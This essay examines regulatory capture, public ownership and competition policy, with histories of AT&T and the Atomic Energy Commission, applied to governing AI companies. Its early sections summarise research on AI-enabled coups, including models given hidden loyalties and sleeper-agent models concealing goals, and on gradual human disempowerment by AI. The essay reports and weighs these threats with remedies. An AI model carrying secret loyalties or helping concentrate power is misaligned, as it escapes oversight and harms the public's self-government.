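George Stigler thought that regulators usually end up serving the industry they regulate, which economists call *regulatory capture*. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that this happens because companies have more reason than the public to take part in regulation. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $1 each and gives ten companies $10 million each. Every company will send lawyers to hearings that no household would follow to save a dollar. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. An AI safety rule that only the largest developers could afford to follow might protect them from new competitors in the same way.

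Seven years after Stigler's article, Congress deregulated the airlines against the wishes of most of the large carriers, and it later abolished the board. This is hard to explain if the industry had fully captured its regulator. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often infer capture simply because an industry benefits from a rule. They see capture as a matter of degree and think good institutional design can limit it.

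In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argued that economic planning threatens freedom even when officials are honest, because it requires more agreement than a free society has. Voters may agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on what it should contain, so parliament leaves the decisions to officials, who have to force them on everyone who disagrees. Hayek also thought that dividing control among many owners reduces the total amount of power, because no single owner can do what a central planner can. Public-choice economists such as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock added that officials pursue their own interests, as business people do, so a market's failure does not prove that a government would do better.

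Hayek's comparison works only if people can turn to another employer or seller. He accepted this in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), writing that the owner of a spring in an oasis could coerce the people who depend on it. A company with the only AI system good enough for a country's army would be in a similar position. Much of western Europe has also had a large public sector for decades without losing free elections, although a large public sector is far from the comprehensive planning Hayek feared most.

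### How AI could make coups easier

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal is an unreliable check, and Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989. Still, anyone planning a coup has to consider that soldiers might disobey.

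Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for cooperation. Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The argument concerns systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can also control robots. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors.

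| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI soldiers or officials obey a president or general even when an order is illegal | Train AI to follow the law; divide command so that no one person directs enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A company's chief executive hides a loyalty in one AI system, which builds it into later systems, including military ones | Independent audits of models, training data and code; military AI from several suppliers |
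| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else for hacking, weapons design or political strategy | Tell legislators and auditors what internal models can do; give several parties access |

Military AI could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting a coup. For example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival might train its robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Secret loyalties are more dangerous when one developer has exclusive access to stronger AI, because auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find what the developer has hidden. A coup might not require control of the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene.

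The historical part of this argument has good evidence. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The part about AI, in which a company's internal model leads to a disloyal army, is an extrapolation and still hypothetical. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

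A leader on the way to seizing power could also remove many of the safeguards. Forethought replies that outsiders control some of them, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to the government. Many potential coup leaders are also probably opportunists, who would act only if they found it easy. The point about opportunists seems stronger than the one about contracts, because a government that can't rewrite a supplier's terms can still threaten the supplier or choose another one.

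Davidson and his co-authors also advise against merging all advanced AI development into one government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. No outsider would know enough to audit such a project, and the army would depend on a single supplier. But a single project would remove the pressure to race that Gan modelled. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she preferred a compromise in which an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would hire several competing developers.

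### How people could lose power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without anyone planning it. Voting and consumer choice help to keep governments and markets serving people, but they think the need for human work may matter even more. A state depends on its people in three ways that AI could weaken:

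- **Taxes.** A state that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. This reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits.
- **Force.** Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so a government can't antagonise the population too much.
- **Law.** Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law could also become too complex for ordinary people to use.

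Competition drives the change, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Legislators could try to protect human work, but companies that profit from replacing it would use some of the profit to influence legislators and public opinion, much as in Zingales's circle. People might even grow richer while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would outbid them.

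Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a small group of people ends up in control. This is a clearer case of power concentration than Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which even the people at the top might lose control to AI systems. Hadshar expects three processes to reinforce each other: deliberate seizures of power, economic change, and a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. In her interview with Qureshi, she imagined an America that still holds elections, but where party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

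The best comparison for these scenarios is a *rentier state*, a country whose government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but don't let them choose their rulers, and this arrangement is closer to what Hadshar describes.

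Researchers dispute whether oil causes this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross found that it has helped autocrats stay in power, mainly since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, countries with strong institutions may have less to fear. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, and a country whose economy ran on AI might not.

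There is little direct evidence that AI has started to disempower people in this way. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, so the dependence on human labour was still in place when they wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports what its authors call the first large-scale study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants. They found that some users treated the AI as an authority and appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment also became more common over time in the user feedback they analysed, but they couldn't say why. Because the study concerns individuals, it doesn't show whether governments are becoming less responsive.

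Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse, while strikes, protest movements and new laws hardly appear. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't establish which side would win. Hadshar herself calls the economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative" in her 80,000 Hours profile, and accepts that power might stay widely distributed if AI progress is slower or existing institutions adapt.

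### Four kinds of instrument

**Rules** such as licences, safety tests, price limits and liability for damage leave a company in private hands but limit what it may do. A regulator enforces them, courts can overturn its decisions, and the legislature controls its budget. The company may still capture the regulator, especially if the regulator has to rely on the company's own tests. Giving the regulator more power is only a partial answer because, as Hadshar warns in her 80,000 Hours profile, oversight that prevents a company from seizing power could make it easier for officials to seize it. Forethought recommends giving information about AI capabilities to legislators from all major parties and to independent auditors as well as to the executive, which would make both kinds of abuse harder to hide.

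**Public ownership** gives the government a say in a company's decisions. The government can own all of the company, part of it, or a *golden share*, which carries special rights, usually vetoes, however small the stake. As an owner, the state can block a decision without waiting for the company to break a rule. But it also profits from a company that it has to regulate, and if it owns the only supplier, Hayek's objection applies fully. Legislators and public auditors have to check the ministers who control the shares, and military secrecy can prevent this. Publicly owned computing centres have a similar problem. In an opinion piece, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) warns that these centres shift control over access from investors to whoever writes the rules for sharing the computers.

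**Competitors** can be public, such as a state laboratory, or private. Governments can help private competitors enter a market by breaking up monopolies or by legally requiring patent holders to let others use their patents, which is called *compulsory licensing*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Competitors check one another as long as customers can switch between them, but they don't check what the whole group does. Armstrong's team found that adding more competitors can make a race more dangerous. A competition authority can stop competitors from merging or fixing prices, and courts can review its decisions.

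Open models or public computing centres may not help on their own. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, outsiders can inspect it, but few can afford the computing power to train a rival. Lovén argues that public computing centres offering only closed models would create a new gatekeeper, and so favours combining public computing with open models.

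**Limits inside the company** include independent directors, trusts, special shares and published rules for how its models should behave. Insiders know the most about what a company is doing and can act before it causes harm. But by North and Weingast's reasoning, a company's promise is credible only if someone else, such as a court, a state attorney general or a customer with a contract, can enforce it. Forethought wants internal safeguards to bind senior executives too. For instance, a company could require several people to approve any use of a model without its safety restrictions, and could divide development among separate teams. Employees can also refuse to take part or tell outsiders what they have seen, but they would lose this power if the company replaced them with AI.

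## The Bell System: a private monopoly under public rules

American officials tried most of these instruments on one company over about seventy years. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) owned local telephone companies across the country, the long-distance lines that joined them, the equipment maker Western Electric and, from 1925, the research centre Bell Labs. People called the group the Bell System. In 1956 it controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

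The table lists the five main steps in the government's dealings with AT&T. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order.

| Step | What AT&T gave up | What AT&T kept | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | Its stake in the telegraph company Western Union; free purchase of competitors; exclusive use of its long-distance lines | Every company it had already bought | The Justice Department and AT&T, by letter |
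| Federal control, 1918–19 | Legal control of its network for a year | Its owners, managers and dividend | Congress and the president, then the postmaster general |
| Communications Act, 1934 | Some freedom over interstate prices, accounts and new lines | Its monopoly | Congress, then a new commission |
| Consent decree, 1956 | Royalties on 7,820 patents; all business outside telecommunications | Western Electric | The Justice Department, under pressure from the Defense Department |
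| Break-up, 1984 | Its local telephone companies | Long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs | The Justice Department and AT&T, with a judge's approval |

### From competition to one system

AT&T's first monopoly rested on Alexander Graham Bell's patents. When these expired in 1893 and 1894, many small companies began selling telephone service. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the number of connections then grew by 20% a year, up from 6%, and that by 1907 AT&T had only about half the market. Rival networks usually didn't connect, so a shop that wanted to reach every customer in town needed two telephones. The two together still typically cost less than one had under the monopoly.

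Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907, after the Morgan banking interests took charge of the company. He wanted a single national telephone system. AT&T bought some competitors and agreed with others to stay out of each other's territory. Vail also dropped the company's opposition to price regulation. This was probably a small sacrifice, since competition had been destroying the company's profits and a regulator would allow some.

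The Justice Department eventually objected to the purchases, and AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, settled the dispute in a letter dated 19 December 1913. AT&T promised to sell its stake of about 30% in Western Union and to connect independent local companies to its long-distance lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. It also promised not to buy a competitor if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator, objected. The same day, President Wilson wrote to his attorney general welcoming AT&T's offer to adjust to "the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

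The promise soon weakened. By 1917 the government let AT&T buy a competitor's lines if it sold as many to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. As long as the numbers matched, AT&T could buy out its rival in one town and sell out to its rival in another, leaving customers in both towns with no choice of company.

Janson and Yoo nevertheless think the Kingsbury Commitment slowed AT&T more than most historians believe. They put much of the blame for the return of monopoly on the government's year running the telephone system.

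### A year under the Post Office

In July 1918, Congress let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems for the rest of the war, with the House voting 222 to 4 in favor. Wilson put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. Burleson had wanted a public telephone system for years, but the Post Office had nobody who could run one. He told the companies' staff to carry on as before, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the network.

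Like Vail, Burleson believed in a single system. He ordered companies to plan mergers and approved 34 between competing telephone systems. When an undersea cable company refused to combine its operations with a rival's, he removed its managers. He also approved charges for new connections and higher prices for calls. AT&T's shareholders kept their dividend of $8 a share, which the government had guaranteed. The Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the companies' losses, $9 million of it to AT&T.

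State regulators won injunctions against some of the price rises in ten states, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions by eight votes to one, holding that the federal government's war powers came first. Congress was a more effective check. The price rises had angered customers, a strike had turned the unions against Burleson, and he failed to persuade Congress to keep the network in public hands. The government returned it to the companies at the end of July 1919.

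It helped that the original law had limited federal control to the war. But nobody undid the mergers, and in 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge with the ICC's consent, much as Burleson had recommended. The ICC approved nearly all of AT&T's later purchases.

### Fair treatment and fair prices

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate telephone service, while state commissions continued to regulate local prices. The act treated AT&T as a *common carrier*, a business that must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, on published terms and without unfair favouritism. For example, a railway that is a common carrier can't refuse one farmer's wheat as a favour to another farmer. Traditionally, carriers owed this duty to customers but not to competing carriers, so the independents had needed a special promise from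 AT&T before they could use its long-distance lines.

The other half of the system was price regulation. A regulator typically lets a utility collect

revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of its equipment)

Suppose a telephone company has $1 billion of equipment, an allowed return of 8%, and $400 million a year of costs, depreciation and taxes. It may collect $480 million a year, which covers those expenses and an $80 million return. This limit rules out the highest monopoly prices, but a company that can pass on its costs has little reason to cut them. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that such a company may also buy too much equipment. If investors would accept 6%, every extra $100 of equipment earns the shareholders $2 a year more than they require.

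The Bell telephone companies also bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, another part of the Bell System. If Western Electric charged a telephone company $120 for a switch that should have cost $100, it kept the extra $20. The telephone company could count the full $120 as equipment and earn 8% on it. To prove the overcharge, a regulator had to know what the switch should have cost. But independent manufacturers sold so few switches that there was hardly a market price for comparison, and Bell's own accountants had the best cost figures.

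In this way a regulator can come to adopt a company's view of its industry without bribes or promises of jobs. When AT&T faced a second big lawsuit decades later, two former heads of the FCC's telephone bureau testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

The FCC sometimes defended the monopoly outright. In 1955 it upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. AT&T had argued that such attachments could harm telephone service. A federal appeals court overturned the decision a year later.

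### Free patents and a closed market

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department opposed this because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and on the Bell System to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, then wrote to Brownell that the separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

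The decree of January 1956 closely followed AT&T's list of concessions. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and later patents for a reasonable fee. It could no longer enter any business outside telecommunications. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier. The episode is a clear case of structural power, in that the government gave up its main demand against a company it depended on.

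The free patents mattered more than the subcommittee expected. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer studied the patents' effect on later inventions by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949.

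| Citations by other companies, per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations fell in both groups as the patents aged, but by 0.020 less for Bell's. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year, so the decree raised citations by about 17%. The gain was 32% among young companies and inventors with few patents, and about 6% among everyone else.

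These figures come from the 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues. As a check, it also reports citations by General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had agreements to share patents with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. These companies did not start citing Bell's patents more, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technology probably doesn't explain the result. Citations are still an imperfect measure of innovation, since an invention can be cited without ever becoming a useful product.

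Almost none of the increase was in telephone equipment, even though about 42% of the patents were mainly useful there. The published article (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) likewise finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. The most likely reason is that a company could now copy Bell's telephone technology but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

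Xerox, the dominant maker of photocopiers, is a useful comparison. The economist Robin Mamrak found that when the US government made Xerox license its patents in 1975, innovation rose within the copier industry itself, mainly among Japanese competitors. Their copiers did not need to connect to a network that Xerox controlled.

### The break-up

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, with many of the same complaints. The Defense Department objected again, but this time the lawsuit continued. AT&T settled in 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement after demanding changes. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. In return, the government lifted the 1956 ban on AT&T entering other businesses, including computing.

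The local groups were still monopolies, but they no longer profited from favouring AT&T's long-distance service or Western Electric's telephones. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to a little over half by the mid-1990s.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) points out that mergers have since put the old AT&T back together in important respects. One of the regional groups bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name.

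### Did regulation tame the monopoly or protect it?

A centenary article in CircleID (2013) described the Kingsbury Commitment as the start of an officially approved monopoly and part of Vail's plan. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* argues that even the duty to connect independents strengthened AT&T's control. This is plausible because a local company that could use AT&T's long-distance lines had less reason to help build a rival network. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, would be expected to blame regulation, but Burleson's mergers and the Hush-A-Phone decision support its case.

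Defenders of regulation can point to the spread of the telephone. About 37% of American households had one in 1940, and more than 90% did in 1970. Americans also had far more telephones per person than the British, whose Post Office ran the network. But Americans were richer than the British and became much richer over those decades, so regulation can't explain all of the growth or all of the gap with Britain.

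Rural service fits poorly with the defenders' argument. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 39% in 1920 to 25% by 1940, according to the University of Michigan. The Depression was partly responsible. The share recovered after 1949, when Congress began offering cheap loans to rural telephone companies and cooperatives, so public money did some of what Vail had promised a single system would do.

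Bell Labs is a serious argument for the regulated monopoly. Its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell, and the company's steady, regulated profits could fund research that might not pay off for decades. The public later got free use of many of its patents. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with helping to start the independent semiconductor industry.

Both readings seem right about different things. Regulators had some success in limiting what AT&T charged and which industries it could enter, but they also kept out companies that might have replaced it. AT&T's political power never put it beyond the reach of the law, since the Justice Department and a judge eventually broke it up. But its value to the military helped it delay the breakup for 28 years after the first settlement.

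### Treating AI companies like telephone companies

Two American law professors want to apply some of these tools to AI. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warns that concentration in AI could discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds that a few companies dominate several layers of the industry and that some operate across layers. Google, for instance, is active in all four main layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

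One of their tools is a utility-style duty to treat customers equally. A cloud company would have to offer a start-up the same terms as a developer it had invested in. Another is *structural separation*, which would stop a company that rents out computing power from also owning models that compete with its customers'. Google would then have to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models.

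A rule requiring equal treatment still leaves the owner with a reason to cheat, so a regulator has to catch any cheating. Separation removes that reason, as the 1984 break-up did for the local telephone companies. The 1956 decree also suggests that publishing a model for anyone to copy would do little for competition if a few companies still controlled the computing power or the customers.

But AI customers are much less captive than telephone customers were. AT&T owned the only wire into most homes, whereas many businesses can switch to another model by changing some software. Sitaraman restated the antimonopoly case in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat its American rivals with far less money. DeepSeek's success seems to weaken that case for models, though less so for chips and cloud computing. Brookings sees signs that models are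 becoming interchangeable and expects developers to look for profits in applications, where they can make it harder for customers to leave.

Separation also has drawbacks. A company that designs its chips and models together may build both better. And if separation led to more competing developers, the race that Armstrong's team modelled could become more dangerous.

A duty to serve everyone is a poor fit for a dangerous product. AI developers need to turn away people who want help with a cyberattack, so Brookings makes an exception for security and safety. But a developer could use the exception to turn away a rival, as AT&T cited network safety to keep out other companies' telephones. In the late 1970s the FCC dealt with AT&T's exclusions by setting public technical standards and letting any telephone that met them connect. An AI regulator could similarly publish the conditions for access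 to risky capabilities and let rejected customers appeal.

Price regulation would probably be the worst part of the Bell model to copy, because regulators spent years on single disputes. AT&T introduced a bulk discount called Telpak in 1961, and the FCC was still arguing with the company about its price in 1976. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a model would be out of date before a regulator had worked out its fair price.

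The formula would also reward developers for building more data centres. If demand fell short, customers would have to pay for the unused ones unless the regulator could show that the spending had been unwise. This would work only if customers could not switch to another supplier.

Brookings accepts that technology moves too fast for detailed technical rules and wants an expert agency to regulate companies' behaviour instead. The agency would first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and customers, and then deal with safety and other harms. Brookings considers the second step impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they can't see. This argument confuses access for inspectors with access for competitors. A law can let inspectors examine a model without making its owner sell it to competitors, so safety checks can start before the market is competitive.

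Rules about behaviour can also be slow. The FCC needed more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to carry out the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was meant to open telephone and cable markets to competition. Separation needs less supervision once in place, but the second Bell case took nine years from lawsuit to break-up. A government could separate AI companies sooner by passing a law than by suing them, but it would have to guess which layer of the industry will matter most in ten years.

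## Atomic energy: a public monopoly opened to private firms

The US government paid to build the atomic energy industry, so it did not have to take it away from private owners. The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. After the war ended in 1945, Congress had to decide who should control the factories, the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them.

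### The choice between two bills

The War Department helped draft the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a commission sweeping powers over atomic research and allowed military officers to hold its top posts. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the penalty for breaking the bill's security rules would have been ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. President Truman urged Congress to pass the bill on 3 October 1945, and the House committee initially allowed a single day of hearings.

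General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that only government control could prevent misuse. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, accepted the bill with some misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it. They went to Washington, gained the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters, and won a second day of hearings. In a petition quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they warned that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its secrecy rules could hide the decisions people might want to criticise.

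Truman dropped the bill. Senator Brien McMahon proposed another, which put five full-time civilians in charge and gave them custody of the bombs. But in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the mood in Congress hardened. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, two important changes came in April: a formal role for the military and a severe secrecy clause.

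Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, but this seems inconsistent with the text of the law. The scientists had objected to ten years in prison, yet the final act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

### What the 1946 act did

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the United States, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could lend small amounts of the material to laboratories and hospitals, but had to take it back from anyone who broke its safety rules.

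Private companies stayed on as contractors. The Manhattan Project had just over 5,000 direct employees when the AEC prepared to take it over, while its contractors had more than 50,000. General Electric, for example, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State but owned neither the plant nor the plutonium.

The act also made secrecy the default. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, except what the AEC chose to release. This information was secret from the start, without the usual decision by an official to classify it, so a physicist working alone with published sources could in principle create a state secret. In 1979 the government used a later version of this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer said he had used only unclassified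 sources, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### How democratic was it?

On paper, the AEC met most of the conditions for democratic control. The president chose its members with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Courts could review its decisions. Before licensing any civilian use of atomic energy, the AEC had to report on the likely social and economic effects and then give Congress 90 days to respond. It also had to keep a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber.

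Those 18 people made up about 3% of Congress. The other 513 members voted on atomic budgets largely on trust, and voters knew even less. In late 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners agreed by three to two. McMahon, by then the joint committee's chairman, lobbied for the bomb. Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, after a mostly secret debate.

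Secrecy also protected the AEC from embarrassment. In an internal memo of April 1947, the agency told staff to keep documents about radiation experiments on people secret if their release might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The memo became public only in the 1990s. The scientists had predicted this abuse in their petition, and the joint committee did not prevent it.

Hayek's warning about a single employer also applies here. The act barred anyone from seeing restricted data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Because the government controlled almost all of this research, he could not continue the work for someone else.

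The government had good reasons to keep bomb designs secret, and civilian control was an achievement. But checks such as elections and court cases depend on people being able to find out what officials have done, and few people outside the joint committee could.

### Private reactors and the question of who would pay

By 1954 the case for a public monopoly had weakened. *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the change to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 and to Republicans on the joint committee who had always preferred private ownership. The American monopoly on atomic weapons had already ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

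The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence. It included separate provisions for construction permits, public hearings and judicial review (US Congress, 1954). The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies until the law changed in 1964.

Few companies wanted to build reactors, because coal was cheap and a bad accident could ruin even a large manufacturer. A study for the AEC in March 1957 estimated that a very unlikely worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had no accident record to work from and would cover only $60 million per reactor.

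Congress filled part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which worked as follows:

1. The owner of a large reactor bought the full $60 million of private insurance.
2. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more. This is an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses.
3. Nobody was liable for anything above the total of $560 million, including the companies that had designed or supplied the reactor.

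The government charged $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The operator of a 700-megawatt reactor paid $21,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover. At that price, taxpayers would lose money if full payouts happened more than once in about every 24,000 years of reactor operation.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with an industry pool. If an accident cost more than private insurance covered, the owner of every large reactor would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. By 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the pool could supply $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, which meant the industry could cover the full $560 million, and the government's promise ended.

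The same structure still exists, with larger sums. Each site needs $500 million of private insurance. If damages from an accident exceed that, every owner owes up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that makes a pool of roughly $15.8 billion and brings the cap to about $16.3 billion. The 1957 cap, adjusted for inflation, would be roughly $6.5 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive.

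The table divides up the $7 billion accident from the 1957 study and an imaginary $100 billion accident under today's rules.

| Who would bear the cost | $7bn accident in 1957 | $100bn accident today |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.06bn | $0.5bn |
| Reactor owners jointly | None | $15.8bn |
| Federal government | $0.5bn | None, unless Congress votes for it |
| Victims, unless Congress helps | $6.44bn (92%) | $83.7bn (84%) |

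In both cases, the people harmed by a very severe accident bear the largest share of the losses. The law now requires Congress to consider further compensation, which Congress could fund with money from the industry or from taxpayers, but victims have no enforceable right to a particular sum.

The cap may cost victims less than the table suggests, because a company without a cap could go bankrupt. The Supreme Court made this point when it upheld the law in 1978. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet after the 2011 Fukushima accident the plant's owner, Tepco, could pay victims only with huge state support. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap. A 1966 amendment to Price-Anderson also spares victims of a serious accident from having to prove fault. For people already living near a reactor, a guaranteed $16.3 billion may well be worth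 more than an unlimited claim on a bankrupt company, though some of those reactors might not have been built without the act.

Economists treat the liability cap as a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to pay for insurance against damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules that Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

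The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how likely a catastrophic accident is. The subsidy is roughly the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. For the $100 billion accident in the table, a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a subsidy of about $840,000 a year, while 1 in 10,000 gives $8.4 million. We can't tell from American experience which probability is closer to the truth. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the country's worst commercial reactor accident, insurers paid about $71 million, far below any of these limits.

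### A promoter that was also the police

The AEC was supposed to help the nuclear industry grow and to keep it safe. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety committee found too little evidence that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC withheld the committee's report from the public and issued the construction permit anyway. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

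The Fermi dispute did improve the law. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress made the safety committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. But the AEC still controlled most other safety research. In 1964 and 1965 it commissioned an update of its worst-case study to cover larger reactors. The update suggested that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, and the AEC withheld it until 1973. Small-scale tests around 1970 also raised doubts about emergency cooling systems. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts said the agency had played down their concerns.

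The joint committee wasn't much of a check by then. It handled nearly all atomic legislation, and many of its members had spent years promoting nuclear power. Concentrating oversight in a few well-informed legislators had made it possible to supervise a secret programme, but it also left most of that oversight to the programme's supporters.

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, while another agency took over research and the weapons plants. Congress acted partly because of the AEC's conflict of interest and partly because of the oil crisis, during which President Nixon wanted a single agency for all energy research. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

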